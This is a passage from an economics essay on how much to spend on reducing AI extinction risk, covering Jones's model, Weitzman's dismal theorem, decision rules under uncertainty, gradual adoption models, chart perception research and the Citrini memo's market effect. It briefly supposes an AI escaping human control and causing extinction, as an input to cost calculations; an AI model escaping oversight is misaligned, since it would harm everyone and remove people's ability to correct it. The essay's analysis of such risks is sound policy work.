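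Each run also calculates the best spending for someone who knows the true values. A government has to choose one amount without knowing them, and it shouldn't simply use the mean of the 10 million optima. If it wants to maximize expected utility, it should average the benefit of each possible budget across all the cases and then choose one budget.

### What the money would buy

The size of the risk can be compared with surveys and forecasts, but there is nothing similar for the effectiveness of spending, and Jones doesn't say what the money would pay for. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this point in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. He contrasted the well-defined costs of responding to Covid-19 with the less clear nature of an investment in AI safety. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also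 affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down.

The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to curtail the technology's progress dramatically. If he is right, most of the cost of reducing the risk would be lost growth. Jones's model can't include this cost because it assumes that safety measures don't affect future income.

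Models can differ widely in how effective they assume safety spending to be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the risk of permanently losing human control from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting risk. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months of rapid progress. In Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by a similar proportion costs more than a year and a half of the country's GDP. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not estimated probabilities. Neither model uses data on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes.

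Spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of Jones's paper, notes that people who work on AI safety often accuse each other of making the danger worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world less safe than spending nothing. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because in it, more spending never raises the risk.

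The same calculation can be done for asteroid defence, where the remedy is better understood. In 2022 NASA deliberately changed an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that about $3 billion of US spending has lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies that the government values an American life at about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone with 30 years left to live. With the $750,000 figure in Jones's model, the baseline calls for no spending, even before any correction.

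Chevalier doesn't conclude that the lower value is the right one. Her figure is better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend. People may care about extinction but put little pressure on governments to act because they find small probabilities hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since it would benefit from their spending anyway.

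### How much survives a lower estimate of the risk

Jones defends acting on such thin evidence on the grounds that his conclusion holds across wide ranges of values and doesn't depend on concern for future generations. The second point is politically useful. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the interests of distant generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Despite his doubts, Lashkari urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

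The wide ranges are less reassuring than they look because they are centred on a risk of 1%. According to Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot*, the economist Noah Smith had put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%, and Jones's baseline gives zero spending at that level. A sceptic could reasonably start lower still, with a range from 0 to 0.02%, centred on 0.01%. Nearly all of the 10 million runs would then give zero spending, even with the mismatch in Jones's favour. At a risk of exactly 0.01%, his formula justifies spending only if almost every other input is at the most favourable end of its range.

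A low central estimate of the risk doesn't always mean a low average. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, has an average estimate of about 0.5%. Expected utility depends on the average, so this person should spend as much as someone who is certain of 0.5%, if the spending is equally effective in both cases. To rule out spending, a sceptic therefore has to be confident that the high estimates are wrong, not just think them unlikely.

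Jones made a more modest claim to Stanford GSB, saying that he can't name the right number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is much easier to defend than 1% of GDP. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted *New York Times* column, cites an estimate that the world spends a little over $100 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Another $100 million would cost each American about 30 cents. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by three in 100 million. Even if the risk is only 0.01%, the extra money would need to reduce it by just one part in 3,400.

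## Deciding when no probability can be defended

Even the case for an extra $100 million a year depends on a rough estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, with no figure better supported than the rest, has no single number to put into Jones's formulas. Climate economists met this problem years earlier, and their argument started from a result by Martin Weitzman of Harvard University.

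In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied dangers with no known upper limit and few past cases to learn from. He found that protection against them can have unlimited value under standard economic theory, and named this result the dismal theorem.

### How scarce data produce a fat tail

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and the logarithm of future consumption is random, drawn in the simplest version from a bell curve. People know where the curve is centred but not how wide it is, so they estimate the width from past observations.

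Someone who knew the width of the bell curve could ignore extreme falls, because a draw ten standard deviations below the centre has a probability of about one in 130 billion trillion. With only ten observations, though, they have to allow for the past having been unusually calm and the true curve being wider. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's *t*-distribution, on which the same draw has a probability of about one in 1.3 million. With 154 observations, one for each year of growth on the Dallas chart, the probability is about one in a billion billion, which is still roughly 100,000 times the probability on the bell curve.

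The new curve has a fat tail, meaning extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate averages. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

Marginal utility is the value of a little extra consumption. When the risk aversion coefficient *γ* is 2, marginal utility is 1/*c*², so it rises a hundredfold if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level. Because the draw is a logarithm, doubling it reduces consumption to a hundredth instead of a tenth, which raises marginal utility to 10,000. Doubling the draw again raises it to 100 million.

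Weitzman asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. Leaving impatience aside, the amount is the average marginal utility across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The table simplifies this to a few separate outcomes and assigns a 1% probability to consumption falling to a tenth of today's level. Each doubling of the distance then makes the outcome about eight times less likely if people have three observations, and about a thousand times less likely if they have ten.

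| Lowest consumption included (today = 1) | Disasters' contribution, three observations | Disasters' contribution, ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 15,600 | 2.1 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 195 billion | 93,000 |

Ordinary futures add about 1 to each total. With ten observations, an economist who stopped at a hundredth of today's consumption would think the total had settled, but two rows later it is far larger. At each step the probability shrinks by a constant factor while marginal utility is squared, so the rise in marginal utility always eventually outweighs the fall in probability. The total therefore has no finite limit, and any figure an economist reports depends on where the calculation stops.

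Wynne and Derr gave the extinction line little weight because there was little evidence for it, which is the usual approach. Weitzman argues instead that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the harder the event is to ignore.

He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to extreme climate change, but judged climate change the most critical, partly on what he called raw intuition. He mainly compared the disasters by how much people know about the probability of the worst outcomes. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions. Advanced AI looks more like climate change by this test, because people know little about how likely its worst outcomes are.

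### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who tested economic data for signs of a singularity, accepted the theorem's mathematics but doubted that the theorem applied widely. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he says that it holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the fullest account of those conditions.

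The draft applies the fat tail to consumption instead of its logarithm. Suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is 10^*k* times less likely than the one before. Marginal utility rises by a factor of 10^*γ* at each step, so average marginal utility stays finite if *k* is larger than *γ*. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

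To estimate *k*, Nordhaus collected ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of at least 15% occurred in 11% of the periods. He estimated *k* at about 4.2 for these falls and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. He took 3 as a representative value and concluded that the theorem would hold only if *γ* were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

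That threshold is right for average utility but too generous for Weitzman's theorem, which concerns average marginal utility. Average marginal utility already becomes infinite when *γ* reaches *k*, so a *γ* of 3 is enough if *k* is 3, and a *γ* of 2.4 is enough if *k* is 2.4. Jones uses *γ* values of 2 and 3, so the historical record is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. The record is also very weak evidence about extinction, because it contains only disasters that left survivors, neighbouring countries and someone to compile the statistics.

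His objection about spending is stronger. In the usual utility formula with *γ* above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that could end consumption would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, this is worth paying at any probability of impact above zero, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Anyone who accepts unlimited spending on climate change for this reason would have to accept it for asteroids, engineered diseases and every other danger that could end consumption, which is impossible because world income is limited.

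Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policy. It gives the value of a guaranteed unit of consumption, but governments can't buy such a guarantee. If nothing a government does would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect its choices, however bad they are. A country setting AI policy should therefore count only the part of the danger that its own decisions can change.

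Weitzman answered an early version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). This seems the right way to read the theorem, because the infinity comes from a convenient formula, but the sensitivity to the cut-off remains when the formula changes.

### Why the floor becomes decisive

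Weitzman had already removed the infinity himself. He set the utility of death at zero, as Jones does, and assumed that people die if consumption falls below some minimum. Nothing can then be worse than the minimum. When *γ* is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + *λ*) of today's consumption, where *λ* is the value of a life measured in units of today's consumption. The share of consumption worth giving up to remove a risk *q* of catastrophe is

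share = *qλ* / (1 + *qλ*)

The table applies this formula to a risk of 0.5%.

| Value placed on life (*λ*) | Minimum consumption (today = 1) | Worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6, from Jones's work | 1/7 | 2.9% |
| 100, Weitzman's rough figure for one person | 1/101 | 33% |
| 1,000, his example for civilisation | 1/1,001 | 83% |

The first two rows differ partly because they measure different things. Jones's six is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, so the 2.9% is a sacrifice that people would make every year. Weitzman's 100 is the value of a person's whole remaining life relative to one year's consumption. But Weitzman chose the 1,000 in the last row to illustrate how much more civilisation might be worth than the people in it, which no one has a way to measure.

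The floor changes the problem more for extinction than for climate change, because extinction leaves no poor survivors whose marginal utility could rise without limit. Each person alive today would lose a finite amount, and the expected loss is that amount multiplied by the probability of extinction. If the probability is uncertain, only its average matters. The dismal theorem therefore gives no reason to treat extinction as infinitely bad, unless the loss includes an unlimited number of future people.

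That average is still hard to find. Suppose someone knows only that the risk lies between 0.1% and 10%. If every percentage in the range is equally likely, the average is about 5%. If each tenfold step is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to be below 1% as above it, the average is about 2.1%. Both assumptions look like neutral ways to express ignorance. When *γ* is 2 and AI raises growth to 10%, Jones's break-even risk is 4.9%, so someone who made the first assumption would reject the AI and someone who made the second would accept it.

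### Pindyck's charge of false precision

If results depend this much on arbitrary choices, a detailed model can mislead people by hiding those choices. In *Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2013) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes this charge against integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate. He says we learn "very little" from them, because the modeller picks the discount rate, the damage formulas have no basis in theory or data, and the models cannot be used to learn anything about a catastrophic outcome, which matters most.

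According to Weitzman, most of the models estimate damage by multiplying consumption by 1/(1 + *aT*²), where *T* is the warming in degrees and *a* is a constant. He thought that e^(−*aT*²) would make more sense at high temperatures. If both formulas are set to give a loss of 2.5% at 2.5°C of warming, they give almost the same results at temperatures people have experienced. At 20°C, the first gives a loss of 62% and the second 80%. A computer model can calculate either result to several decimal places, but no existing data can show which formula is right.

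Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, repeats that the models' apparent precision is illusory and can fool policymakers. He recommends a simpler, more transparent approach. In the passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he says that the likelihood of a catastrophe and the damage it would do matter most. Economists would reason from a few openly subjective estimates of these quantities instead of hiding them in a large model.

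For AI, such an estimate could fit in a few lines, and anyone who disagreed could see which number to dispute. Suppose a policy would halve a one-off risk of extinction and cost 1% of consumption every year. With Jones's value of life and *γ* at 2, the policy is worth its cost if the original risk is above about 0.34%.

The charge applies only partly to the economics of AI risk. Jones's growth models are small and their guesses are easy to see, but his 10 million simulations of safety spending suggest more precision than the guessed ranges can support. Still, simple estimates contain no more evidence than complicated ones, and a model can reveal contradictions that informal reasoning misses. Some economists and climate scientists have replied to Pindyck that policy analysis needs some kind of model, and that they can correct the flaws.

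### Several catastrophes at once

A sound calculation can also lead to a bad decision if it considers only one disaster at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a society facing several possible disasters, such as nuclear terrorism, a deadly virus and climate change. They find that the society should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worth its cost on its own.

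For example, suppose five unrelated dangers each have a 2% chance of killing everyone, and removing any one of them costs 10% of consumption permanently. Removing one danger is worth 10.7% of consumption under Jones's utility formula with *γ* at 2, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But paying for one makes people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more and the second project is no longer worthwhile. Paying for all five would cut consumption to 59% of its original level and leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

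The problem arises because the projects are large. If each cost 0.1% of consumption, paying for one would barely change the case for the others. A modest increase in AI safety spending can therefore be judged on its own, but a programme costing several percent of GDP must be weighed against everything else that might prevent a catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, warns that judging such events in isolation can lead to policies "far from optimal".

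### One choice under three rules

Some decision rules don't need a single trusted probability. To compare them, suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI that would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but might cause extinction. The government believes the risk of extinction from this AI is between 0.1% and 10%. Jones's model with *γ* at 2 gives a total utility of 325 without the AI, 341.7 with it if people survive, and 0 if they don't.

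The simplest rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the government holds the AI back because extinction is worse than slow growth. It would do the same if the risk were one in a billion, or if the AI could cure every disease. Weitzman worried that a precautionary principle of this sort would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. The rule also provides no way to choose if holding the AI back could lead to extinction too, for example through a pandemic that only the AI could have stopped, because both options then have the same worst outcome.

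A variant compares regrets, meaning the utility lost by making the wrong choice. Holding back a safe AI would lose 16.7 units of utility, while allowing a deadly one would lose 325, so the government again holds back. The benefits count to some extent under this rule, but the government would allow the AI only if a safe one at least doubled total utility.

Under a less extreme rule, the government judges each option by the highest risk in the range. At a 10% risk, the AI's expected utility is 90% of 341.7, or about 308, which is below 325, so the government does not allow it. If the AI also halved mortality, total utility with survival would be 458. Ninety percent of that is about 412, so the government would allow the AI. Under this rule the government weighs benefits against risk, which it never does under the worst-case rule.

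The rule's weakness is that the decision depends on whoever sets the top of the range. If the range stopped at 4%, the government would allow the AI even without the effect on mortality. One more expert who put the risk at 50% could reverse the decision in either case, even if nobody else changed their mind. Giving some weight to the bottom of the range makes the rule less sensitive to such an expert, but it is equivalent to using a single probability again. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, the government would hold back if the top had more than about 48% of the weight, which is the same as holding back when a single estimate exceeds about 4.9%.

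A government can avoid choosing a weight by comparing the break-even risk with the whole range. It allows the AI if the break-even risk is above the range and holds it back if the break-even risk is below. If the break-even risk falls inside the range, the evidence isn't enough to decide.

| Benefits of the AI | Break-even risk | Worst outcome | Highest risk in the range | Break-even against the range |
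|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | Hold back | Hold back | Undecided |
| 10% growth, *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | Hold back | Hold back | Undecided |
| 10% growth and half the mortality, *γ* = 2 | 29% | Hold back | Allow | Allow |
| 10% growth, *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | Hold back | Allow | Allow |

The last column is the most informative because it shows which disagreements matter. If the AI would halve mortality, people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% should reach the same decision, so they don't need to agree on the number. If the AI would only make people richer, they need better evidence about the risk or agreement about *γ*. The rule's drawback is that it gives no recommendation in the cases people argue about most. A government still has to choose what to do in those cases, even if it chooses to delay.

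The comparison also assumes that the model is right. The mortality benefit is as speculative as the extinction risk, and an AI company could get a favourable result by promising longer lives, so the benefits need a range too. If the AI had a 50% chance of halving mortality and a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged, average utility with survival would be about 400 and the break-even risk about 19%. That is still above the range, but much closer to the estimates of the most worried forecasters.

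### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Averaging over a range of probabilities has a different weakness, which Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates. If the possible loss has no limit, a large enough loss makes the expected loss large, however improbable it is. Suppose someone claims that a computer program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the existence of 10^22 future people. The expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number alive today. If a sceptic makes the probability a thousand times smaller, the claimant can make the number of people a thousand times larger, so a government that followed this reasoning would spend its money on whichever scenario had the largest claimed loss.

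One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Weitzman objected that economists already did this when they cut off the tail, and that the thresholds were arbitrary. A threshold also makes the decision depend on how people describe the danger. Officials who ignore anything less likely than one in a million would act on a danger with a probability of one in 100,000. But if an analyst divided that danger into 20 equally likely mechanisms, each would have a probability of one in two million, and the officials would ignore them all.

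Putting a limit on the possible loss works better. If the calculation counts only people alive today, or discounts later generations, assuming a larger loss eventually stops changing the answer. But the limit is a moral choice that strongly affects the answer, much like Weitzman's floor.

Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of AI extinction by 2100 is far above the levels at which reasoning from tiny probabilities becomes a problem, and governments routinely act on smaller risks. That objection is fair to arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people, but critics sometimes use it to dismiss all concern about AI extinction. Someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion can reasonably ignore it, but they are then disputing the estimate rather than how to handle small numbers.

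### Moving slowly while learning

The rules above assume that the decision is made only once. A government could instead introduce AI gradually and adjust as evidence arrives. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove harmful.

In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to the new technology, but there is some probability that the technology will turn out to have harmful uses. If this disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first and the others follow as confidence grows.

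Acemoglu and Lensman's example sets the initial probability of disaster at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't abandon it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Growth is 2% with the old technology and either 2.6% or 3.8% with the new one, and the discount rate is 4%. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology brings 2.6% growth and almost 60 if it brings 3.8%. The table gives more of the adoption timetable, calculated from their formula.

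| | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| Remaining probability of disaster when all have switched | 2.8% | 1.3% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner should adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress also means larger damages. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the possibility that adoption can't be reversed.

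In the model, the government does best to allow the AI where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and to hold it back elsewhere until the danger looks smaller. Private companies would adopt it too fast, because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors choose freely whether to use it while high-risk ones wait until a set date. They compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on high-risk uses.

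Gradual adoption makes a wrong estimate less serious, but the government still needs a starting probability. Acemoglu and Lensman took a figure of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to cover lesser harms. If they had started at 2% instead of 20%, full adoption in the slower case would take about 14 years under their formula, a third as long.

The model also can't represent the AI that the government is deciding about. It requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which rules out 10% growth when the discount rate is 4%. It also measures damage as a finite multiple of output in each sector, but an AI that escaped human control would not stay in the sector that adopted it. After extinction, no sector could switch back, and nobody would be left to apply what had been learned.

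The sharpest dispute is about how people learn about AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice to adopt slowly can reverse if people learn about harms only through real use. People then learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to judge outside real-world use.

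Gans has the better case for harms like these, which people can notice and correct. Learning from real use can help prevent extinction only if smaller failures come first and resemble the fatal one. Gans also finds that legal liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful if it expects to pay for the damage it causes, but no court could make it pay after an extinction.

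Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that years without a disaster are evidence of safety can also fail. If AI becomes dangerous only when it gains an ability it doesn't yet have, their planner would grow more confident during those years for no good reason. Delay would then help only if researchers used the time for controlled tests and better safeguards.

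## Drawing the chart so that readers do not misjudge it

Most people who see the Dallas Fed chart use its four lines to decide how seriously to take each future, often seeing them without the article. They will never compare a break-even risk with a range of estimates. The chart's critics and defenders disagree mainly about what these readers conclude from it.

### The dispute over the extreme lines

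Richey calls the chart's orange line (the trend) serious and its green line (a modest boost) reasonable, but says the red and purple lines are not based on a model, a regression "or even a spreadsheet". He is more worried that a central bank published the chart. He thinks a central bank's job is to measure enthusiasm, and that when it puts extinction on a chart, its reputation for sticking to data makes the idea seem more credible.

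A spreadsheet would not have helped much, because anyone can produce the red line by entering 8% growth. O'Neill and colleagues documented each step of their extinction line, but they still chose the date of the collapse themselves. Richey's point about authority is stronger. Thornhill wrote that the bank had modelled the economic impact of human extinction, although the article it published contains no such model. Moneywise printed the disclaimer that the views are not the Dallas Fed's, then advised its readers to slow down because of "the Fed's own chart".

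Other critics object to scenarios in general. The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* complains that writers who call their work a thought exercise can make improbable claims "without having to vigorously defend them". It adds that people can hold only so many apocalypses in mind and may have stopped listening by the time someone raises a legitimate alarm. A *Nature* editorial complained that "fearmongering narratives" get in the way of dealing with present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

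Wynne and Derr have a good defence in their text, which calls both extreme lines "hypothetical" and discounts them in the next paragraph. A chart with only the orange and green lines would wrongly suggest that income in 2050 must be about $114,000 or $118,000. It would also hide the possibility of extinction, which many researchers take seriously. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to Moneywise, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the leaders of Meta.

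The critics assume that readers will see the lines as forecasts, while the defenders assume that readers will take the caveats into account. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions, mostly with weather forecasts.

### How people read pictures of uncertainty

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes what Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a display of what might happen for a statement of what will happen. They discovered it by accident in an experiment that showed participants a forecast of the next day's high and low temperatures, each with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. Although a prominent key explained every number, 36% of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low.

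Joslyn and Savelli tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a reversed bracket and a key placed inside the forecast, but people still made the mistake at about the same rate. When they removed the picture and gave the same information in words and numbers, 94% of people identified the right temperatures. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) also found that the mistake disappeared when the picture was removed.

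The review gives these percentages without the number of participants, so it is hard to say how precise they are. People also made the mistake partly because they are used to seeing a high and a low on weather websites, an expectation they don't bring to an income chart. But the finding that a key beside the picture failed to correct the first impression probably does apply to income charts. The Dallas chart's main caveat is even further from the picture, in the article.

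Expertise only partly protects readers from misjudging a chart. In one study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters took a deeper colour on a map of the chance of rain to mean more rain rather than a higher chance of it.

Research on hurricane maps is more relevant to the Dallas chart because these maps also show paths into the future. The usual "cone of uncertainty" widens because forecasters know less about where the storm will be later on, but many people think the storm is growing. Fewer people think so when the map shows several separate tracks. However, people then expect more damage if one of the tracks happens to cross their location, even though the tracks are placed randomly.

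*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* supports drawing the paths separately. People who saw separate paths had the smallest overall bias when estimating probabilities, while those who saw plots summarising the paths overestimated substantially. People with weaker number skills were more biased.

To plot separate paths, forecasters run a model many times and draw a sample of the results, so each line is about equally likely and a reader can judge probabilities by counting lines. The Dallas chart looks like this kind of plot, but Wynne and Derr give its four lines very different weights. A reader who counts them would give each future, including extinction, one chance in four. That is about 25 times the chance of extinction by 2050 implied by the AI experts in the forecasting tournament, and nearly 200 times the superforecasters' figure. It is a guess that readers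 would count the lines in this chart, since the experiments were about storms, ice and temperatures.

Words alone are also a poor guide to probability. Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and in which interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. Readers probably differ just as much over "not much weight". Numbers work better, and education makes little difference to how much they help. In the three experiments in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, people who got a temperature range with a stated probability were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than people who got a single figure. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past days, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way.

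### When the outcome is frightening

People may respond less to a stated probability when the outcome is frightening. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical painful electric shock. The median offer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the median offers were $1 and $18.

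Rottenstreich and Hsee attributed this to emotion. Peter McGraw and colleagues later found a similar insensitivity for non-monetary outcomes in general, and argued that people struggle to combine a probability with an outcome that has no number attached. Extinction is both frightening and hard to quantify, so either explanation would apply to how readers judge the purple line.

Joslyn and Savelli describe two studies of tornado warnings that compared maps showing the probability of a tornado with a standard warning area. Where the probability was above 50 or 60%, the maps made people more likely to protect themselves. At low probabilities, people reacted in much the same way to both, so learning that the chance was small did little to calm them.

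The tournament's estimates of extinction are far below 40%, the top of the low range in one of those studies. Printing a probability beside the purple line might therefore correct readers' beliefs without changing how alarmed they feel. It would still be worth printing for anyone who has to make a decision.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint by *Nature*'s editors. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was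 capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
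| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. The second study's result of −0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly misses significance after the correction, and the third study did not reproduce it. Judging by the published *p*-value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be outside the third study's margin of error. That study's participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

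These experiments are reassuring about individual readers but provide less evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes was careful about this when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

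The experiments also can't test whether people tire of warnings, because each participant took part only once. In a study from the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. They find that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. Fatigue could explain this, but most people may also never have found the message gripping. In either case, an extinction line probably stirs readers less than its critics fear.

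### The Citrini memo

Investors, unlike survey participants, lose money when they misjudge a scenario. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted an essay that looked like a test of how investors would react to one. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. In Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface.

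The S&P 500 fell by about 1% the next day. Entrepreneur's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* reports that many of the companies named in the memo fell much further, including the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which each lost more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared it to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners despite announcements that it was a drama. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, which makes the comparison a little awkward.

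There are several reasons to doubt that the memo caused the whole fall. The previous Friday, the US Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the White House had responded with plans for a new 15% tariff. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* attributed the fall to both the ruling and worries about AI. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, although the memo was already public. The market had also had a larger fall before the memo. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports a 1.6% drop on 12 February, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt.

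The fall in IBM's shares is the clearest case of a doubtful attribution. They fell by 13%, their worst day since 2000, and both Entrepreneur and The Business Times list this among the market's reactions to the memo. Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles* instead links the fall to Anthropic's statement that day that its software could help to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

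Economists who study how prices respond to news usually compare the actual movement with an estimate of what would have happened without the news. According to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, this comparison identifies a cause only if no other news falls in the same period. That condition plainly failed on 23 February. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) add in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the estimate almost certainly comes from a partly wrong model, which biases the result even in large samples.

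The memo probably had some effect. DoorDash and American Express each fell by more than 6.5%, and investors had no obvious reason to single out a food delivery company because of the tariff news. A better test would compare the companies in the memo with similar ones it didn't mention.

Even if the memo had caused the entire fall, this wouldn't show that investors had missed the disclaimer and mistaken a scenario for a forecast. They may have read the argument and found it slightly persuasive. If they came to think a 38% crash was 2.6 percentage points more likely, that would be enough to lower prices by 1%, leaving aside timing and any extra dislike of risk. Some may also have sold because they expected others to.

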